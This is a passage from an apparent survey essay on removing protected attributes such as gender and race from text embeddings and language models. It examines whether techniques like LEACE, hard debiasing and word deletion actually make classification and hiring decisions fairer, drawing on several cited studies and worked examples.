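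The edit does not guarantee linear guardedness, because dividing by the standard deviations changes the direction. In the small LEACE example, the two numbers have standard deviations of 2 and 1, and the difference between the group means is (1.6, 0.8). Dividing gives (0.8, 0.8), so u points along (1, 1). After the edit, the women's mean is (0.2, −0.2) and the men's is (−0.2, 0.2). The means are closer but still differ, so a linear classifier could learn to tell the groups apart. Karvonen and Marks say they want to neutralise the influence of race and gender on decisions without necessarily erasing every trace of them, and they tested the decisions.

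The table gives the results with Meta's description, averaged over the four instructions. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap is in favour of Black applicants or women. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Racial gap before | Racial gap after | Gender gap before | Gender gap after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 79.9% | 79.8% |
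| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The edit nearly eliminates the racial gaps and reduces the larger gender gaps. Three of the four models lose about a point or less on MMLU, and Gemma-3 12B loses 3.7 points.

The averages make the edit look more consistent than it is, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points with one instruction and men by 3.2 points with another. An employer would normally use a single prompt, so the gaps for single prompts matter more than the average.

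The edit can also change how many people get an interview. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of White and 59% of Black applicants on average, and afterwards it accepted 67% of both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but closing the gap alone would not raise both rates above 59%. With the simple prompt, where there was little bias to correct, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

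The edit also worked when the model had to infer race from an applicant's college. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of the alumni network of Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or of Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. Mistral favoured applicants from the Black colleges by 7.6 points before the edit and those from the other two by 1.0 point after it. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but if that had been the main cause of the gap, directions derived from race alone would probably not have closed it.

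Directions found from artificial descriptions work on real CVs, which is encouraging because an earlier attempt transferred poorly. Karvonen and Marks report that Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan (2025) erased a race subspace from two smaller models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. This halved the bias in the models' decisions but worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed. The two studies used different models and found the directions in different ways, so it is unclear which difference explains the better transfer. Karvonen and Marks also used CVs from only one field, gave no detailed job description in most prompts, and did not examine age or any racial groups other than Black and White.

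## Whether removal makes decisions fairer

The case for removing an attribute to make decisions fairer has three premises:

1. A fair decision does not depend on the protected attribute.
2. A decision made from an embedding without the attribute cannot depend on it.
3. Attribute removal methods produce such embeddings.

The third premise is at best approximately true, since attackers can often recover part of the information a method was supposed to remove. Experiments are needed to determine whether partial removal still makes decisions fairer. The first two premises have problems that a better removal method would not solve.

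### Blindness and its critics

Elazar and Goldberg call the idea behind the first premise "fairness by blindness". De-Arteaga and colleagues compare it to orchestra auditions in which candidates play behind a curtain, a practice that made orchestras noticeably more diverse. Some orchestras also roll out a carpet or ask candidates to take off their shoes, because the sound of footsteps can reveal a player's gender. Deleting "he" and "she" from a biography works like the curtain, and attribute removal is supposed to work like the carpet by hiding the remaining clues to gender.

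The argument for ignoring gender is most convincing in individual cases. If two biographies differ only in their pronouns, a classifier should give them the same label. But the word-list classifier of De-Arteaga and colleagues labelled some women's occupations correctly only after the experimenters replaced the female words in their biographies with male ones. Among the rappers in this group, it had originally labelled 14.7% as models. Among the surgeons, it had labelled 4.8% as professors and 3.8% as physicians.

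The main objection to removal is that the same words can mean different things when different people write them. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on LinkedIn profiles in which women described their accomplishments more modestly than men. Suppose half of the men and half of the women who apply for a job are qualified. Of the qualified applicants, 80% of the men but only 40% of the women mention an award, and no unqualified applicant mentions one. A program that interviews everyone who mentions an award doesn't use gender, but it interviews qualified men at twice the rate of qualified women. If awards are the only evidence it uses, it can correct this only by treating women's applications differently from men's, which requires information about each applicant's gender.

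Even detecting the problem requires gender labels. Someone who defends gender-blind decisions can accept this, because nearly every removal method needs them too. An employer could use the labels to train and check a program but keep them out of individual decisions. The award example is harder for defenders to answer, unless the employer can find other evidence of qualification that works equally well for both groups.

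Blindness to gender also doesn't prevent a decision from worsening existing inequality. De-Arteaga and colleagues draw on an idea from political philosophy, the duty not to compound injustice. On this view, it is wrong to harm people in ways that build on and worsen injustices they have already suffered. If past discrimination is the reason few surgeons are women, using a recruiting program that overlooks female surgeons violates this duty, even if the program cannot detect gender.

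Other critics want developers to specify the harm before choosing a remedy. Stańczak and Augenstein repeat a warning from a 2020 survey by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues that papers on the same task often mean different things by "bias". They distinguish harms of allocation, such as unfairly denying people jobs, from harms of representation, such as portraying a group through stereotypes. Blindness addresses only harms of allocation because it applies to decisions about people. A translation program that calls every nurse "she" repeats a stereotype without making any such decision.

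### Two meanings of "depend"

The first two premises use the word "depend" in different senses. The first premise naturally reads as a claim about individuals, that changing only a person's gender would not change the decision. A guarded embedding instead ensures demographic parity, which means that decisions are statistically independent of gender across a population.

A decision can be statistically independent of gender and still change when a person's gender is changed, and the reverse is also possible. The edit that sent female nurses and male surgeons to one embedding, and everyone else to another, hid gender completely. But changing "she" to "he" in a nurse's biography moves it to the other embedding, which changes any decision that uses the embedding. The award program does not use gender, yet it interviews 40% of the men and 20% of the women.

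### From guardedness to equal error rates

Elazar and Goldberg argue that on their balanced tweets, guardedness guarantees more than demographic parity. They offer a proof that a guarded classifier also satisfies equality of odds, which for two labels means that both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate (the share of negative cases that a classifier labels positive). Equality for a single label is called equality of opportunity. In outline, the proof runs:

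1. The embedding is independent of the attribute, and the classifier sees nothing else. Its predictions are therefore independent of the attribute too, which gives demographic parity.
2. Half of the tweets in each group are positive and half are negative. The share of a group that the classifier labels positive is therefore the average of the group's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). By step 1, this share is the same in both groups, so TPR₁ + FPR₁ = TPR₂ + FPR₂.
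3. Hence TPR₁ = TPR₂ and FPR₁ = FPR₂.

The first two steps are correct, but the third does not follow, because two sums can be equal when their parts are not. Suppose that the embedding is a single number, 1 or 0, and that the classifier labels every tweet with a 1 as positive:

| | Positive tweets with a 1 | Negative tweets with a 1 | All tweets with a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
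| Group 2 | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50 of 100 |

The classifier predicts 1 for half of each group's tweets, so an attacker who sees only the predictions can do no better than guess the author's group. But the true positive rates are 90% and 60%, and the false positive rates are 10% and 40%. The classifier therefore labels 90% of the first group's tweets correctly and only 60% of the second's. An encoder that handled standard English much better than a dialect could produce this pattern, and an adversary trained only to detect race would not penalize it. On balanced data, guardedness ensures only that the two gaps cancel out. If one group's true positive rate is 30 points lower, its false positive rate must be 30 points higher.

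De-Arteaga and colleagues state that true positive rates are guaranteed to be equal if women's and men's biographies have the same distribution within each occupation. This condition is independence within each task label, a stricter counterpart of the property that TC-LEACE provides for linear classifiers. It can be tested by having an attacker try to predict the group separately within each task label. In the table, an attacker who sees only the positive tweets can guess group 1 for every 1 and group 2 for every 0 and be right 65% of the time.

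When the base rates differ between groups, demographic parity itself makes the error rates differ. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men are nurses, and the rest are surgeons. A classifier that uses a guarded embedding must label equally many women and men as nurses, say 50 of each. At best, the 50 women are all nurses, and the 50 men are the 20 male nurses and 30 surgeons. Demographic parity then holds exactly, but the true positive rate for nurses is 62.5% for women (50 of 80) and 100% for men.

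In this example, no guarded embedding can equalise both error rates and still be useful. If women and men had the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f, the classifier would label 80t + 20f women and 20t + 80f men as nurses. Guarding requires these numbers to be equal, which happens only if t = f. The classifier would then label surgeons as nurses at the same rate as actual nurses.

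*Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) shows that no fixed representation can guarantee even demographic parity when the population changes, unless the representation is useless for classification. Any useful classifier labels at least two kinds of text differently, and in a new pool of applicants, most women may write one kind and most men the other. An employer that buys an encoder with gender removed would therefore have to check it again on its own applicants. A single representation also cannot guarantee equal error rates for every task, because error rates depend on the true labels. A designer needs labelled data from each task to take those labels into account.

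### What happens when the gendered words are gone

De-Arteaga and colleagues measured how deleting words, the simplest form of removal, affects decisions. They trained three kinds of classifier to predict occupations from biographies with and without explicit gender words, and computed the gender gap in true positive rates for each occupation. Deleting the words narrowed the gaps and left accuracy roughly unchanged.

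But women still did worse in occupations with few women, and men in occupations with few men. After the deletion, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.85 to 0.74 for the word-list classifier, from 0.86 to 0.71 for averaged word vectors, and from 0.82 to 0.74 for a recurrent network.

This pattern can compound if each round of selection supplies the candidates for the next. The ratio of women to men among correctly identified surgeons equals their original ratio multiplied by women's true positive rate divided by men's. With the word-list classifier before the deletion, one round reduces women's share from 14.6% to 11.6%. If both rates stayed the same, ten rounds would reduce it to about 1%. Imbalances also grew over time in a more realistic simulation by De-Arteaga and colleagues, in which the gap changes with the share of women.

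They also looked at which words the recurrent network weighted most heavily. A network trained without pronouns gave more weight to "women", "wife" and "husband" than one trained with them. When tested on biographies that still contained "she", it also gave that word more weight than the other network did, even though "she" was absent from its training data. This was possible because its word vectors already placed "she" near other female words. A developer who deletes gendered words from the training data but not from real applications may therefore increase the network's reliance on those words.

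The network also gave some weight to "women" in occupations with little or no gap, so using gender information does not always lead to unequal true positive rates.

### Hard debiasing can widen the gap

In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) tested projection on the same biographies. They trained a recurrent network to predict occupations, using different versions of GloVe vectors as fixed inputs. Standard hard debiasing preserves gender in words such as "he" and "she", while a strong version removes it from every word. The strong version also equalises pairs, so "he" and "she" end up with identical vectors.

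The table gives the gap in true positive rates, averaged over the occupations regardless of its direction. The last column shows how well a linear classifier predicts gender from the network's final representation of a biography. Prost and colleagues did not report this for the last two rows.

| Word vectors | Occupation accuracy | Gap (points) | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 81.8% | 9.1 | 86% |
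| Gendered words deleted | 80.4% | 7.0 | 68% |
| Standard hard debiasing | 80.7% | 11.9 | 88% |
| Strong hard debiasing | 81.7% | 6.9 | 66% |
| Strong version, projection only | 81.5% | 10.3 | – |
| Strong version, equalising only | 81.7% | 8.0 | – |

Standard hard debiasing made the classifier less fair. Prost and colleagues explain this by the mix of words in a biography, about 95% of which are neutral. In the original vectors, each neutral word leans slightly towards one gender, mostly at random with respect to the subject. Averaged over all words, the gender component was −0.166 for men's biographies and −0.138 for women's, with so much overlap that it was a poor guide to any one person's gender. For the gendered words alone, the two groups separated clearly. Hard debiasing sets the gender component to zero only for the neutral words, which removes their noise and makes the subject's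 gender easier to detect.

This explanation fits the standard version, but not the result for projection alone. Projection removes the gender component from every word, including "he" and "she", yet the gap still grew from 9.1 to 10.3 points. Prost and colleagues suggest that projection does not properly handle explicitly gendered words, which still differ in other directions. That would explain why the gap did not shrink, but not why it widened. They report one figure for each version and do not measure how much results vary between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

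Equalising has more effect here than projection, although it did not improve WEAT scores in Vargas and Cotterell's tests. It gives both words of a pair the same vector, so the network receives identical input for "he" and "she". This is close to deleting the words, but the input still shows that there was a pronoun, which may be why accuracy hardly falls.

### Do embedding scores predict unfair decisions?

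Most research on debiasing word vectors measures success by WEAT or a similar score, on the assumption that a better score means fairer applications. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this assumption. They made word2vec and FastText vectors more or less biased, either by dropping sentences from the training text or by moving finished vectors closer together or further apart. They then trained one program on each set of vectors to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and another to detect hate speech, in English and Spanish.

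WEAT scores and task bias had no consistent relationship. On the pronoun task, they had a moderate positive correlation when the vectors came from word2vec and none when they came from FastText. In English hate speech detection, WEAT scores correlated with bias in the share of hateful tweets that the detector found, positively after finished vectors were edited and negatively after the training text was changed. The choice of embedding method could also affect task bias more than the stereotypes did. With unaltered FastText vectors, the detector's precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women, but with unaltered word2vec vectors it was 4 points lower.

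Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left projection out of their tests because it barely changes a word's neighbours, so they expected it to improve WEAT scores without changing decisions. Their results are therefore evidence against WEAT as a measure of progress, and only indirectly against hard debiasing.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, object that the two measures often tested different stereotypes. For example, WEAT might compare mathematics with the arts, while the pronoun task concerned doctors and secretaries. Katô and Miyao repeated the experiment with 45 versions of the vectors and took the words for WEAT from the task data. The table gives the range of correlations across both embedding methods and several measures of task performance.

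| Task bias | WEAT with words from the task | WEAT with standard words |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

With matching words, WEAT predicts bias on the pronoun task very well. Part of the improvement may have another cause, since Katô and Miyao also changed which words they made more or less biased. In the first column, they altered the vectors of the occupations used in the test, so it is not surprising that the results moved together. Even when WEAT was zero, the program did better on stereotyped sentences, by about 0.1 in F1, which ranges from 0 to 1.

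Matching the words hardly helped for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that the pronoun task resembles WEAT because both link an occupation to a gendered word, whereas a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. If they are right, embedding scores will be least informative for tasks that depend on a whole text, such as judging a job application.

Language models show the same sensitivity. An earlier study found that one measure of gender bias inside a model strongly predicted its bias on a task. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the test but computed the internal measure on a different dataset from the task's, and the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025). *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) argues that such results are unsurprising because stereotyped associations and unequal performance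 can be independent of each other.

### Before or after fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a pre-trained language model on their own task. Removing gender once, before fine-tuning, would be convenient because they could all use the resulting model. Without a shared model, each new task may need its own attribute labels and its own choice of fairness measure, as Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*.

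Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether such early removal carries over to decisions. They applied SentenceDebias to the word vectors of RoBERTa, fine-tuned the model on biographies without pronouns, and compared its true positive rates for men and women. The removal weakened the model's association of pronouns with occupations, but after fine-tuning the model still recognised male surgeons at 1.3 times the rate of female surgeons. When they subtracted 50 times the usual amount, the gaps across occupations still correlated at 0.96 with those of the unedited model. The gaps also stayed mostly constant in size, which the correlation alone would not show.

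They then replaced RoBERTa's weights with random ones, which erases everything the model learned in pre-training. Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the gaps stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.93), so the model must have learned them from the biographies. A statistical analysis supported this. A 10% increase in the share of women in an occupation went with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates, while the model's original associations made almost no difference.

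Steed and colleagues also tried balancing the biographies by dropping some from the more common gender in each occupation until the numbers were closer. Balancing the numbers does not remove other differences between, for example, male and female nurses' biographies. With pre-trained RoBERTa, it hardly changed the gaps either (a correlation of 0.94).

In a second task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia, Steed and colleagues measured how often the model wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned any of 50 identity terms. Pre-trained RoBERTa classified the single word "gay" as toxic, and it kept its biases even when the terms were removed from the fine-tuning data. A model without pre-training lost the biases when the terms were removed, but a few mentions in the fine-tuning data brought them back. A model seems able to learn to associate identity terms with toxicity from either pre-training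 or fine-tuning data, so cleaning only one of them achieves little.

These experiments concern removal that fine-tuning can undo. They are weaker evidence about removing gender from a finished model's last layer, and weaker still about models that nobody fine-tunes. When Karvonen and Marks edited language models that made hiring decisions directly from a prompt, the racial gaps nearly vanished. The removal method may also matter. Steed and colleagues report that Jin and colleagues reduced bias on later tasks by first fine-tuning the model with an objective that penalised bias, instead of projecting out a subspace.

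### Removal compared with simpler remedies

If hiding the attribute is what makes decisions fair, then methods that hide it better should produce smaller gaps. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, tested this by comparing several kinds of remedy on the sentiment of tweets and the occupations in biographies:

- **Removal.** INLP and diverse adversaries try to hide the attribute. So does a new method, which trains the encoder to place texts with the same task label close together while mixing the protected groups.
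- **Resampling and reweighting.** FairBatch changes how often training uses examples from each group, depending on the current gaps. Another method gives the examples different weights to bring the groups' losses closer together.
- **Open use of the attribute.** A method called Gate uses the person's group as an input to the prediction, and balances the training data so that the model does not learn accidental correlations.

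The new method hid the attributes best. Across all the methods, however, Shen and colleagues found no correlation between how well an attacker could predict the attribute and the size of the gap in true positive rates. They had expected one because they measured both on the same task with the same embeddings, unlike earlier comparisons with WEAT.

Han and colleagues' earlier results on tweets make this more plausible. INLP hid race much better than diverse adversaries did, but the adversaries reduced the gap far more. Training can keep a classifier from using information that its input still contains.

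Shen and colleagues' method has two versions, one that mixes the groups over all texts and one that mixes them within each task label. Contrary to the theory, the first consistently did better, even though only the second aims at equal true positive rates. Neither achieves full independence, so the guarantees for perfect removal may be a poor guide to which imperfect method works best.

Editing representations sometimes works better than simpler remedies. Deleting gendered words narrowed the gap in occupation classification as much as strong hard debiasing did, but it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points rather than 0.1. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, editing the models' internal vectors closed most of the racial gaps that remained after the models were instructed not to discriminate.

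A developer can also leave the embedding alone and adjust the decisions. Suppose a classifier gives each biography a score and labels everyone above a cut-off as a surgeon. If it recognises a larger share of male surgeons than of female surgeons, the developer can lower the cut-off for women until the two shares, known as true positive rates, are equal on the data used to set the cut-offs. This works whatever the embedding contains. However, it also labels more women who are not surgeons as surgeons, and it can give different labels to two biographies with the same score. The program has to know each person's gender to apply the right cut-off, so developers can't use this method if they insist that decisions be made without knowing gender, or if the law forbids them to treat men and women differently.
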